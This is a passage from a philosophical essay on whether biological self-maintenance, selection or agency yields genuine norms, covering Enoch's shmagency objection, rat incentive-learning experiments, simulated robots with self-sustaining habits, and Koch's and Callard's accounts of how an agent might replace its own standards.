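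Corti suggests that the inference still tempts us because we tend to value the existence of living things, and because we describe cells with verbs borrowed from human action, saying that they *do* things *in order to* survive. The first reason can't fully explain the temptation. Hardly anyone values the existence of cholera bacteria, yet it seems as natural to say that an antibiotic is bad for them as to say that sunlight is good for a rose.

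He thinks theorists could instead stipulate the connection by defining what a part ought to do as what it contributes to closure. They would defend the definition by how much it helps biologists to explain, as Millikan defends her definition of function. They would then have to say in what sense the stipulated norms are objective. Part of the answer is that once we have defined "good for a cell" as "helps it to persist", it is a matter of fact whether sugar is good for a cell, just as it is a matter of fact which cars are fuel-efficient once engineers have defined the term. But the definition doesn't give the cell a reason to persist, any more than the definition of fuel efficiency gives anyone a reason to save fuel.

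### Functions for panic attacks

Justin Garson, who defends a version of the selected-effects account, objects that the self-maintenance account gives functions to too many things. In a panic attack, a woman's heart races, she takes this as a sign of danger, and her fear makes her heart race faster, so the attack keeps itself going. If helping to sustain such a process is enough for something to have a function, her racing heart has the function of frightening her, and a heart that calmed down would be malfunctioning.

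Mossio and colleagues answer such charges by requiring that the parts contribute in different ways. This rules out the candle flame, but not obviously panic, since the racing heart and the frightening thought contribute differently. They can reply better with the later definition of closure, which requires a constraint to stay the same while it channels a process. A racing heart and a frightening thought are passing events, so a single panic attack is a loop of processes, like the water cycle.

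Panic disorder is harder to exclude. Someone who has had several attacks may start to monitor her heartbeat, which makes further attacks more likely, and each attack strengthens the habit. The habit lasts through each attack and shapes it, so the habit looks like a constraint. Mossio and colleagues could say that the relevant system is the whole woman, and that the attacks do nothing to maintain her. But they would need a reason to choose her over the disorder, and the 2009 definition of agency seems to allow a habit to have norms of its own.

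Corti sees Garson's example as a symptom of the flawed inference. Even a definition of closure that excluded every panic attack and included every organism would only pick out the right systems. We would still need a reason to think that their parts ought to do anything.

### The same objection to selection and to agency

Selection faces a similar objection. On the selected-effects account, a heart gets its function from its history of selection, but that history is also just a series of causes. In *Norms of Nature* (2001), the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies denied that such a history creates norms. He also challenged the account's explanation of malfunction, which is its main attraction. Selection favoured hearts that could pump, so a heart that can't pump lacks the property selection favoured, and it isn't clear why it belongs to the selected kind. Millikan answers that it belongs by descent.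 That makes the broken heart a member of the kind, but it doesn't establish that the heart ought to do what its ancestors did.

Davies thinks that talk of norms in nature reflects the way human minds cope with complicated things. Bauer (2015), in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, points out that this view makes it hard to say that animals represent the world at all, because a representation is something that can be wrong. A robin that flies into a window seems to have mistaken glass for open space, but if nothing in nature is ever literally incorrect, the robin has made no mistake. This is a good reason to keep a distinction between correct and incorrect, but not a reason to think that the robin is under any obligation.

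*Agency, shmagency* (Enoch, 2006) raises the corresponding objection about agency, challenging Korsgaard and Velleman's attempt to derive authoritative standards from the nature of action. As *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein, 2015) explains, Enoch is willing to grant that every agent has some constitutive aim and that norms follow from it. He then imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent that lacks the aim, and asks why anyone should be an agent rather than a shmagent.

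Enoch compares agency to chess. Advancing the rook may be the correct move, but if the building is about to collapse, the player should run. The correct chess move matters to her only if she has a reason to play chess. Enoch concludes that the nature of agency gives us only conditional norms, of the form "if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to do this". "If the cell is to survive, it must take in sugar" is also conditional, and neither argument establishes the "if" part.

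### Whether anyone can stand outside agency

Some of Enoch's opponents reply that people can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents. In Korsgaard's phrase, we are "condemned to choice and action". Enoch answers that something doesn't gain authority just by being unavoidable, as someone falling from a great height can't stop falling but doesn't thereby have a reason to fall.

Silverstein defends the constitutive approach but thinks this reply is false, because agency is easy to escape. People escape it whenever they fall asleep. Nobody can intentionally stop acting without first doing something, but Silverstein argues that this doesn't make agency inescapable. He can't leave his office without first doing something in it, such as standing up, but he can still leave.

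Silverstein prefers an argument he finds half-developed in Velleman and in the philosopher Luca Ferrero. To ask "Why should I be an agent?" is to ask for a reason, and only agents weigh reasons. An agent who asks the question can get an answer. People do ask versions of it, such as whether to take a nap, accept a general anaesthetic or jump on a grenade to save their comrades. The norms of agency sometimes recommend that the agent stop being one, and Silverstein sees nothing self-defeating in that. A shmagent can't be asking for a reason, because it doesn't weigh reasons. So he thinks the norms of agency answer the question from every point of view where it makes sense.

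This is a good reply to Enoch if agency has a constitutive aim, but it doesn't work for the argument from self-maintenance. Anyone who asks for a reason to act is already weighing reasons, but someone can ask for a reason to go on living without already aiming to do so. A soldier deciding whether to fall on a grenade can weigh his own survival against other considerations and choose to give it up. He has to be alive to ask the question, but that alone doesn't make survival a norm for him.

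### Norms that come with being a certain kind of thing

Some philosophers think a norm can apply to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. Philippa Foot held that an oak needs deep, sturdy roots, so an oak with feeble roots is defective, whatever anyone wants from it. A cell that can't take in sugar is likewise defective as a cell. This view fits how gardeners and biologists talk, and it doesn't imply that an oak has any reason to grow roots.

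But belonging to a kind isn't enough to make a defect bad for the thing that has it. Physicists call a missing atom in a silicon crystal's regular lattice a defect, yet nothing has gone badly for the crystal. Chip makers even add foreign atoms to silicon to change how it conducts. To explain why feeble roots, by contrast, are bad for an oak, one would probably say that roots help keep the oak alive, which again appeals to persistence.

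### Norms as corrections

Bauer looks for norms in the processes that push a system back when it strays. He starts from the human case of someone who says the fire exits are clear when they are blocked. Her statement is wrong if she is reporting, but if she is stating a rule, the exits are wrong, and anyone who accepts the rule has a reason to clear them. A natural equivalent of such a rule would need a state that the system can depart from and something that tends to bring it back.

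Bauer therefore distinguishes constraints that prevent a system from leaving a state from those that return it afterwards, which he calls *counteractive*. Suppose a system moves at random among three states, A, B and C, with an equal chance of each at every step. It will spend a third of its time in A. Now add a mechanism that always sends it from B or C back to A. From A it is still as likely to go to B as to stay where it is, but if p is the share of its time that it spends in A, then in the long run

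p = p/3 + (1 − p), so p = 3/5.

On Bauer's view, state A is now the norm and the other two states are incorrect. Their incorrectness has effects, since the mechanism acts only when the system is in one of them. Similarly, sweating starts when the body is too hot and cools it.

Bauer denies that continued existence is itself a norm. He thinks a flatworm's position out in the open is incorrect because its light-sensitive cells will move it back under cover, not because a predator may eat it. If something disabled that response, being in the open would stop being incorrect, even though the worm would be in more danger. Bauer accepts that this sounds odd. He thinks that for survival to be a norm, something in nature would have to act on organisms as a judgement acts on a person, and he finds nothing in biology that does.

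His account avoids Corti's objection because he never argues from existence to "ought", and researchers can find his norms by disturbing a system and watching what it does. But the account requires very little for something to have a norm. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl seems to have one, and Bauer agrees that we should expect to find norms outside biology. The account also has trouble with the worm whose light response has failed, because it implies that nothing is wrong with that worm unless some further process, such as selection acting on the population, tends to restore the response.

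### Two accounts of biological agency

Biologists might be entitled to talk about norms because they can't explain what organisms do without referring to norms. *Naturalizing Biological Agency* (Fulda 2025) develops this idea and compares two accounts of agency. Fulda thinks an adequate account has to show what physical arrangement produces agency, and also that goals help explain what causes alone can't. In his view, the self-maintenance account meets only the first requirement, and the philosopher Denis Walsh's *ecological* account meets only the second.

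When a cheetah chases a gazelle, it turns whichever way the gazelle turns. A description of the cheetah's muscles explains how it made each turn. But to explain why it would have turned the other way if the gazelle had, we also need to mention that it was trying to catch the gazelle. An amoeba hunting a smaller organism shows the same pattern with quite different machinery, so the goal explains something the two hunts have in common.

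Fulda calls the relation between a goal and an action *hypothetical necessity*. An action is hypothetically necessary if, in the circumstances, the organism needs it to reach its goal or has no better alternative. With a different goal or in different circumstances, the organism would have done something else. He thinks this relation sets a standard, because it makes some actions appropriate to the goal and others inappropriate.

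He has two objections to explaining goals by self-maintenance. First, a robust organism often has several ways to stay alive, so what it does may be enough to keep it alive without being necessary. Second, an animal that fails to catch an insect usually survives, so its goals can't just be the conditions of its existence. The second objection is weaker against Barandiaran and Egbert's normative field, which measures how urgently a cell needs food and applies long before the cell dies.

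Fulda proposes combining the two accounts, using the ecological one to say what agency is and the self-maintenance one to explain how organisms produce it. He compares agency to viscosity. Water, milk and honey contain different molecules, but all resist flowing to some degree. Physicists define viscosity by that resistance and use the molecules only to explain it. Chemists, by contrast, define oxygen by the eight protons in its nucleus. He thinks the self-maintenance account is wrong to define agency in this second way, by the processes that produce it.

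If he is right, goals are as real as viscosity, which is a strong reply to Davies. But honey has no reason to be viscous. If we can't explain something without a property, that shows the property exists, but it doesn't show that anything has authority. Hypothetical necessity also takes the goal as given. A cheetah chasing a gazelle ought to turn left when the gazelle does, but this leaves open whether it ought to be chasing the gazelle, which is Enoch's point about chess. A guided missile follows its target in much the same way. Fulda says that the missile's goal comes from its designers, but he needs more than the pattern of its behaviour to distinguish it from the cheetah.

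### "Good for its persistence" and "a reason to persist"

"Sugar is good for a bacterium" can mean that sugar helps the bacterium to persist. This is true regardless of what anyone wants, and none of these objections casts doubt on it. Oil is good for an engine in the same sense. But the sentence can also mean that the bacterium has a reason to take in sugar because it has a reason to persist. Facts about closure, selection or goal-directed behaviour do not establish this second claim.

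*The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity* (McPherson and Plunkett, 2024) draws a similar distinction between the "merely formal" norms of board games and social clubs and norms that would settle what someone really should do. A ranking by persistence is formal in this sense, because we can use it to sort events into better and worse without supposing that anyone has to care about the result.

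We can rank events by how much they help a cell persist or by how quickly they destroy it, and on the second ranking starving would be good for the cell. But a cell repairs its membrane, replaces its enzymes and often moves towards food, and it seldom does anything comparable to hasten its own decay. This is only a fact about causes, so it creates no obligation, but it does give biologists a reason to measure a cell against persistence. They have no such reason with an engine, which does nothing to repair itself.

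Most work on self-maintenance needs only this modest claim. The normative field, for example, would be the same if the cell had no reason to survive. Selected-effects theorists can call a leaky heart valve a malfunction without supposing that the heart has a reason to pump. Dennett needs neither claim, because he counts a preference as real if attributing it predicts behaviour.

Korsgaard and Velleman need more than the fact that a standard helps keep a system in existence, since they set out to show that a standard has authority over anyone who acts. Korsgaard has to show this for animals too, because she describes an animal's pain as the perception of a reason. When Jonas says that an organism's intrinsic goal is "to be", he may mean only that it works to stay in existence. That is true of most organisms, but it doesn't show that they have a reason to stay in existence. If he means that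 they do have such a reason, he needs an argument that biology can't provide.

### What could settle the matter

Observation can settle most claims about persistence. A biologist can take away a cell's sugar and see whether it dies, or damage its membrane and see whether the cell repairs it. If she found that cells sped up their own breakdown as readily as they repaired themselves, there would be little reason to rank events by whether they help a cell last.

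But no such experiment could show that a cell has a reason to persist. That would take an argument, perhaps that nothing can have reasons unless it has a reason to persist, though the soldier who gives up his life for his comrades seems to be a counterexample. One could also argue the opposite, that a bacterium has no reasons because only something able to consider reasons can have them. Silverstein's reply to Enoch suggests this but doesn't prove it, because something may have a reason without being able to ask for one.

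Suppose researchers discovered that starving hurts a bacterium. Many people would conclude that it has a reason to avoid starving, and perhaps that we have a reason to feed it. The discovery would matter a great deal, but only to people who already think pain is bad, because no one can learn that pain is bad by looking through a microscope.

Some philosophers doubt that the question is worth asking in these terms. Howard and Laskowski argue in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II* that the concept of authoritative normativity isn't useful enough to keep using. If they are right, there may be nothing left to ask about a bacterium once we know what helps it persist, though the soldier with the grenade would still have to decide what to do.

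## What happens when survival, reproduction and wants pull apart

A bacterium that finds sugar survives, and if it survives long enough it divides. This makes it hard to tell whether its standard of better and worse is getting sugar, surviving or reproducing. In other organisms, one of these can happen without the others, and the accounts of where standards come from then differ on what counts as success.

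### Salmon, bees, addicts and botanists

A sockeye salmon stops eating around the time it leaves the sea. It swims upriver on its reserves, spawns, and dies within a few weeks. This is a success on the selected-effects account, where the fish's standard comes from natural selection, but if the standard comes from self-maintenance, the fish is destroying itself. In 1961 O. H. Robertson reported that kokanee, a landlocked form of sockeye, lived years longer than usual if he castrated them before they matured. The operation did the fish good on the self-maintenance account, although on the selected-effects account it stopped them from doing what much of their anatomy is for.

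Organisational theorists can give the same answer they gave about milk, and count parent and offspring as one self-maintaining system. Spawning then helps maintain that system, even though it kills the parent. But the standard now belongs to the larger system rather than to the parent fish, whose own metabolism is still failing.

A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually can't pull her barbed sting out of its skin, so she tears her abdomen open and dies. She was unlikely to have offspring anyway, so selection can't have favoured stinging by giving her more of them. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton showed how it could work through her relatives. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

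rB > C,

where C is the number of offspring the helper loses, B is the number the relative gains, and r measures how closely they are related. For half-sisters, r is 1/4. If stinging costs a worker 0.01 offspring on average, the gene spreads if it gives her half-sisters more than 0.04 extra. Organisational theorists could treat the colony as the self-maintaining system and the bee as a part of it, like a skin cell that dies to form the body's outer layer. But a bee also has a metabolism of her own, and by its standard stinging is about the worst thing she can do.

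Neither animal poses a problem for people who infer preferences from behaviour. They can predict a salmon's route by assuming that it wants to get back to the stream where it hatched, but not by assuming that it wants to stay alive. Frankfurt's account barely applies to either animal, since neither considers which of its desires to act on.

Addiction separates wanting from enjoyment as well as from survival. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson argue that wanting depends on large, robust brain circuits that use dopamine, while pleasure depends on smaller, more fragile ones. They think addiction makes the wanting circuits oversensitive, so an addict can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. The drug is bad for him by the standard of self-maintenance. A selected-effects theorist would add that selection kept the wanting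 circuits because they steered animals towards things like food. The theorist would then have to decide whether the addict's circuits are malfunctioning or, like those of the frog that snaps at a pellet, working normally but responding to the wrong thing. Frankfurt would ask whether the addict endorses his craving. An observer could predict most of the addict's week from a desire for heroin, and his visits to the clinic from a desire to stop.

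During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, botanists guarded a seed collection that included rice, and several of them starved to death without eating it. Hunger is one of the strongest bodily needs, but it did not determine what they did. They failed by the standard of self-maintenance. Selection might explain why people are loyal to a group, but guarding seeds did nothing for the botanists' own descendants. Korsgaard and Watson can explain the case most easily, because the botanists acted on a principle that they would have defended.

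### Rats that have to learn what hunger does to a food

Experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine suggest that rats partly have to learn to work harder for food when they are hungry. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 study in which Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for protein pellets or a starchy solution, both new to them. He then made some of the rats hungry and let them press the lever again, but delivered no food, so that they couldn't learn from it during the test. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Only rats that had already had the new food while hungry pressed more when they were hungry again.

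The same thing happens in reverse. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) reports that rats trained while hungry to press a lever for food pellets pressed just as much when they were full, unless they had since eaten the pellets while full. It also happens with thirst, in an experiment that Burton and Balleine (2022) review in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*. Hungry rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they favoured the action that had earned the solution only if they had drunk it while thirsty.

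An animal learns what a food is worth in a given bodily state by eating it in that state. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, call this *incentive learning*. Burton and Balleine report similar results for warmth and sex. They also cite work in which food-deprived rat pups did not look for food unless they had eaten while deprived before.

The experiments usually used foods that were new to the animals, so they don't show that an adult rat must relearn each day that hunger makes its usual food worth having. The size of the effect depends on how much training the rats have had. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) found incentive learning in mice too, but one of its comparisons used groups of only 5 and 11 animals.

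A hungry rat needs food whether or not it has tasted the pellets a lever delivers. In Barandiaran and Egbert's terms, its normative field has risen, but it doesn't press the lever any harder if it hasn't tasted them. So a need doesn't automatically become a preference that guides action. For actions like lever pressing, the hungry rat first has to eat the pellets.

### A lever that predicts salt

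A second experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 rats with tubes for squirting liquid into their mouths. When one metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, the rats then got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. After a lever on the opposite wall appeared, they got sugar solution, and after a third, nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

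After at least 50 pairings of each kind, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as if it is badly short of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the salt lever came out with no salt water after it, and the rats went to it on its first appearance, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day, although they had never tasted salt that strong without disgust. They still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever had lost most of its attraction.

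Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). If we leave out rewards that come later, the attraction of a cue is

r + ln κ,

where r is the value the animal has learned for what the cue predicts, and κ depends on the state of its body. Suppose that r is −2 for the salt lever. In a rat with normal sodium, κ is 1 and ln κ is 0, so the lever repels it. If a shortage raises κ to 20, ln κ is about 3 and the attraction becomes +1. The two terms have to be added, because multiplying −2 by any positive number would leave the lever repulsive.

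But the same κ would give the third lever, for which r is 0, an attraction of 3, and the rats ignored that lever. So κ has to rise for salt in particular, and the formula doesn't explain why. The obvious explanation is that rats inherit a connection between sodium shortage and the taste of salt. These rats had no chance to learn it, and animals that had to learn it might die before they did.

Robinson and Berridge note one weakness in the design. Because the rats had already learned to approach one metal lever for sugar, they may have found it easier to start approaching another. That can't be the whole explanation, or the rats would have approached the third lever too.

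### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

One explanation is that the experiments tested two different kinds of learning. The rats in the salt experiment didn't have to do anything to get the salt. They had learned that one event predicts another, which psychologists call Pavlovian learning. Balleine's rats had learned that their own actions produced food. Burton and Balleine argue that bodily needs act directly on responses to Pavlovian cues, but affect deliberate actions only through the animal's experience of consuming the reward.

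*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the key factor is how near the reward is. The salt lever came out only eight seconds before the squirt, whereas a rat that pressed Balleine's lever still had to walk to the food tray, open its flap and start eating. The post proposes that the brain's innate circuits respond to what the animal expects to taste almost at once, and barely register what it expects after several more steps. It retells Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily, when he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off happily to find more watermelon, and felt ill only when he got near the stalls.

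Salt might also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) describes it as the only known food that an animal will avoid or work for depending on the state of its body. But salt can't account for the whole difference, because Balleine found both results with ordinary food. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed the lever slowly but often opened the flap. Hunger therefore affected flap opening directly but affected lever pressing only after incentive learning, in the same animals during the same test.

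The flap result could fit either of the other two explanations, since opening the flap is the step nearest the food and may also be a Pavlovian response to the smell. According to the LessWrong post, a follow-up study in 1995 found that incentive learning mattered only slightly for actions just before the food and more for earlier ones, which supports the nearness explanation. A further test could use a cue that comes half a minute before the salt. If rats learned to avoid this cue but did not approach it when short of sodium, the kind of learning couldn't be the whole explanation.

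On either explanation, bodily need changes how much the animal values a taste, and everything else it wants gets its value from tastes. This fits the view that natural selection supplied a few rankings and learning extends them. It fits less well with the idea that an animal's preferences simply express what its metabolism needs.

### A robot with inverted vision

Some theorists have built models in which the standard doesn't depend on metabolism. In 2000 Di Paolo simulated a robot with two light sensors, two motors and a small neural network. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) traces the idea to a 1962 experiment by the psychologist James Taylor, in which a person adapted to distorted vision.

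Di Paolo set a target range for the activity of each of the robot's neurons. When a neuron's activity left its range, its connections to other neurons began to change, and they stopped changing when the activity returned. He used artificial evolution to find networks that steered the robot towards lights while keeping the neurons within their ranges. None of these robots had experienced disturbed vision before he swapped their left and right sensors. After the swap, a robot turned away from the lights, its neurons left their ranges, and its connections changed. In successful runs, the robot approached lights again after a long period of these changes.

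Nothing in the robot measures whether it has reached a light, although it looks as if it wants to reach one and has found a new way to do so. If it had happened on a stable pattern of activity while sitting in the dark, its connections would have stopped changing and it would have stayed there. By the mechanism's standard, then, stable activity is better than unstable activity, and the robot seeks light because Di Paolo's artificial evolution linked stable activity to seeking light. He also chose the limits, as Ashby chose the homeostat's 45 degrees.

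In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) returned to models of this kind and asked whether habits could be autonomous in their own right. The 2009 definition of agency allows for such autonomy at a level above the organism.

### Habits that keep themselves going

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a model of such a habit without using any reward. They compare the habit to a path across a field, where walkers wear down the grass and the worn grass attracts more walkers. Their simulated robot records the states of its sensors and motors and how those states were changing. When it is in a similar state again, the record pushes it to repeat what it did before and pulls it towards familiar states.

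Each entry in the record has a weight w, which changes at the rate

dw/dt = −1 + 10d.

Here d is 1 when the robot is in exactly the state the entry describes, and falls almost to 0 a short way from it. An entry therefore loses one unit of weight per unit of time when the robot is elsewhere, and gains nine when the robot is there. It holds its weight if the robot spends a tenth of its time in that state. If the robot stays away for 1,000 units of time, the entry's influence falls to about 15 per cent of its initial level. The habit causes the robot to keep performing it, and would fade if the robot stopped.

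Egbert and Barandiaran forced a robot to move back and forth on one side of a light for 20 units of time, then let it control itself. It kept moving the same way, and when they returned it to its starting place, it soon settled into the same rhythm. In another test, they trained robots for 100 units of time, some to approach a light and others to avoid it. Both habits outlasted the training, even though the experimenters kept moving the robots to random places. Habits also formed in robots that started with 5,000 random entries and no training.

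The light-seeking and light-avoiding robots follow the same rule, so whether a robot seeks or avoids light depends on its history. A robot's body also affects its habits. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) compared a robot that could see with one that could hear, and found that habits formed with the same sense were more alike than habits formed with different senses.

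These habits are precarious, as a cell is. Egbert and Barandiaran didn't specify which ones should survive, but they did write the rule that strengthens whatever the robot repeats. Their comparison with a path is also open to Corti's objection, since a path grows over when people stop using it, and nobody thinks they ought to have kept walking on it. The model shows that a pattern of behaviour can sustain itself, but whether a lapse is bad for anything depends on whether self-maintenance creates norms.

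### The norms of habits and social roles

Many theorists in the tradition that grew out of Varela's work think that habits have their own norms, distinct from those of metabolism. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* (2020) presents this view. On this view, a habit "calls" for its exercise, and exercising it makes it last. Two ways of tying a shoelace may work equally well, but one feels right to a person because it is her habit. Other theorists extend the idea to social identities, so that a nurse who stops behaving like a nurse is failing to maintain that identity, even if her health improves.

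In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain a well-known mistake that babies make. An adult hides a toy several times under cloth A, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it under cloth B while the baby watches, but the baby still reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama locate the error in a lack of coordination between the baby's goals and the movement patterns it has learned. The reach isn't bad for the baby's metabolism, and they don't appeal to evolution to explain what is wrong with it.

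The philosopher Laura Mojica sees a problem with basing all of these norms on self-maintenance. If living things interact with the world to maintain themselves, it is unclear how they could follow a group's norms or acquire habits that make no difference to who they are. In *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, Mojica (2021) responds by distinguishing the individual with a point of view, for whom things can matter, from the self-maintaining system that an interaction belongs to, which supplies the criteria for judging that interaction. Earlier theorists had combined the two. They may be the same, as when a cell swims towards sugar, but they don't have to be.

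Mojica's view fits the botanists well. Each of them had a point of view, and their institute was a system that lasted only as long as people did its work. Guarding the rice was right by the institute's criteria but disastrous by those of the botanist's own body. Mojica's view also covers the bee, if a bee has a point of view.

An action usually belongs to several systems at once. Somebody who informs on his brother may help to maintain a secret police force and destroy a family, and the theory has to specify which of these systems sets the criteria. It also has to explain why he cares about those criteria. On a poster about her work, Mojica suggests that people who interact repeatedly become sensitive to new possibilities and acquire needs unrelated to staying alive. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people learn, and psychologists would have to test it.

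*The only wrong cell is the dead one* raises the more basic objection, drawing on Wittgenstein, that talk of norms makes sense only for social beings and is paradoxical when applied to a lone organism. If so, the bacterium has no norms, and the nurse's social norms can't be a later version of metabolic ones.

### A new standard or a new object

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described a man who first went to sea to earn a living and years later, as a rich banker, still longed for the sea. The man may have acquired a new standard, by which being at sea is good in itself. Or he may have come to value the sea by a standard he already had, such as a liking for excitement.

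Many psychologists and biologists prefer explanations of the second kind. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) describes their usual assumption that evolution made certain outcomes, such as food, rewarding in themselves, and that learning plays a key role in working out when they are worth having. The salt lever is a clear example. It attracted the rats only while they were short of sodium, so they were judging a new object by a standard they already had.

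If the lever had kept attracting the rats after their sodium returned to normal, that alone would not have shown that they had a new standard. Heavily trained rats will often keep pressing a lever for a food that has since made them ill. They seem to respond to the lever automatically, without aiming at anything. A new standard should guide behaviour, so that the animal looks for another way to meet it when the usual way stops working.

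The test is whether the animal keeps pursuing the thing when it no longer serves any older want, and whether it finds new ways to get it. The banker's longing would pass this test if calm voyages pleased him as much as stormy ones, equally exciting work on land did not satisfy him, and he took up sailing when he couldn't get a berth on a ship. An addict who no longer enjoys heroin but finds a new dealer when the old one moves away also seems to pass, unless he takes it only to avoid withdrawal. Egbert and Barandiaran's robot would probably fail, because it can return to its old pattern but cannot look for a different route to the same result.

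The practical difficulty is that one can always suggest another older want. Perhaps the botanists wanted their colleagues' respect, or had promised to guard the collection. If they would have eaten the rice once they knew that a duplicate collection was safe elsewhere, they cared about saving the crops. It is hard to see how respect could explain their choice if they would have guarded the only collection even when nobody would ever find out.

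## Whether a system can replace its own standard

If Allport's banker really did come to value the sea for itself, the change happened gradually over years of sailing, without his deciding on it. Deciding on a new standard looks harder, because anyone who adopts a standard for being better judges it by one she already has. Her first standard may still not govern all the later ones. A constitution governs the laws that a parliament makes under it, but countries do replace their constitutions, sometimes by a procedure that the old one laid down.

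### Koch's four regimes

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes three things a system might change. A *rule* is any structure that constrains what the system does, such as a habit or strategy. A *mechanism* changes rules, and a *criterion* selects or judges the changes. In Ashby's homeostat, the connections between the magnets are the rules, the stepping switch is the mechanism, and the 45-degree limit is the criterion.

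Koch sorts systems into four regimes by the deepest thing that changes:

- In the *fixed* regime, nothing does. A vending machine responds to coins and buttons by the same table all day.
- In the *local* regime, a low-level rule changes. A dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to expect food when it rings. A standard model of conditioning raises the strength of this expectation, V, by αβ(λ − V) at each meal, where λ is its maximum and αβ is the learning rate. With λ = 1 and αβ = 0.2, V goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.36.
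- In the *structural* regime, a higher-level rule or the mechanism changes. If training raised the dog's learning rate from 0.2 to 0.5, it would learn every later signal faster too.
- In the *evaluative* regime, the criterion changes.

A change at any depth can be blind or *reflexive*. It is reflexive if the system represents what it is changing and this representation helps cause the change. A man whose sense of humour drifts towards his friends' has changed blindly, but if he decides that his jokes are cruel and works on finding other things funny, the change is reflexive.

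Whether a system has changed itself depends on where we draw its boundary, as Ashby argued about machines. Engineers who retrain a language model change it from outside. Koch points out that counting their training software as part of the system does not make the model any more able to change itself.

Koch argues that any definite judgement of a change holds some criterion steady while the judgement is being made. That criterion need not be the same for every judgement, so a system could revise each of its criteria in turn, provided that it never revised them all during the same judgement.

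This still leaves the problem Koch calls the *evaluative lock*. If the system uses its old criterion to judge the replacement, the new criterion's authority depends on the old one. If it uses some other criterion, we need to know where that one came from and why it should decide the matter.

### An agent that could come to value pears

Suppose an agent values only apples. If it keeps this standard it will get 10 apples and 1 pear, and if it adopts a standard that values only pears it will get 2 apples and 12 pears. It can score the two outcomes by the old standard, by the new one, or by a mixture:

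| Way of scoring | Keep valuing apples | Switch to valuing pears |
|---|---|---|
| Apples only | 10 | 2 |
| Pears only | 1 | 12 |
| Weights of 0.6 on apples and 0.4 on pears | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Equal weights | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Each standard wins by a wide margin when judged by itself. A mixture of the standards can favor either one, and the result switches when the weight on apples falls below 11/19, or about 0.58.

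The mixture's result depends on how we compare the two scales, so it isn't a neutral way to choose between the standards. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so each pear could just as well be worth two points on the pear standard. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, switching would then win by 10.8 to 6.8. Neither standard determines how many points on the other's scale equal one of its own.

Something must also set the weights. Suppose the agent starts with a weight of 0.6 on apples and 0.4 on pears, and has a rule that moves 0.05 of the weight to pears whenever it eats one. After one pear, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and switching wins by 6.5 to 5.95. An earlier structure, the rule, produced this change. But the rule doesn't rank pears above apples, and an agent that cared only about apples and foresaw the change would throw the pear away.

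A standard can favour its own replacement. Suppose an agent that values apples has 10 of them, and a farmer offers 11 apples in total to anyone who values only pears. The apple standard favours switching, because 11 apples are better than 10. After the switch, the agent would gladly trade all 11 apples for one pear. The old standard can therefore favour the switch without controlling the choices that follow, so the evaluative lock is weaker than it first appears.

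### Derived or arbitrary

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the American philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) asks whether people can change their values for good reasons. She turns Strawson's regress into a dilemma. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already cared about. If it doesn't, she acquired it by accident or through somebody else's influence, so acquiring it was not her own doing.

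A woman who values her health may come to value running because it keeps her fit, which makes running a new means to an old end. If she used to hate running, we can ask why she took it up instead of caring less about her health. Perhaps she cared about health more than she hated running, in which case her old values settled the matter. If nothing settled it, she changed on a whim.

Thinking harder about her values won't solve this problem. She might notice that her vanity fits badly with her belief in equality and conclude that she ought to care less about her looks. But Callard points out that she would go on caring about them just as much, so she would still have to change what she values.

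The dilemma is about whether a change of standard can be both new and reasoned, so it doesn't show that standards are never replaced. An agent that switches to preferring pears after a head injury has a new standard, though it didn't reach it by reasoning.

### Rebuilding the boat at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their boat on the open sea. Writers now often apply the image to values, to argue that nobody can step outside her own character to repair it. Callard accepts this but thinks they have drawn the wrong lesson. Each new plank on the ship of Theseus, another philosophers' example, has to match the one it replaces, but Neurath's sailors can change the design of their boat as long as they do the work themselves. They could turn a rowing boat into a trireme, or even an aeroplane.

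Imagine a man who values thrift, his family and his church. Because he values his family and church, he decides that thrift has made him stingy and replaces it with generosity. His commitment to generosity and family then leads him to leave the church for a political movement. Finally, his commitment to generosity and the movement leads him to decide that he should not favour his own children over other people's. At each step, two of the three values he then held supported the change, but he ends up with none of his original values, and his younger self might be appalled.

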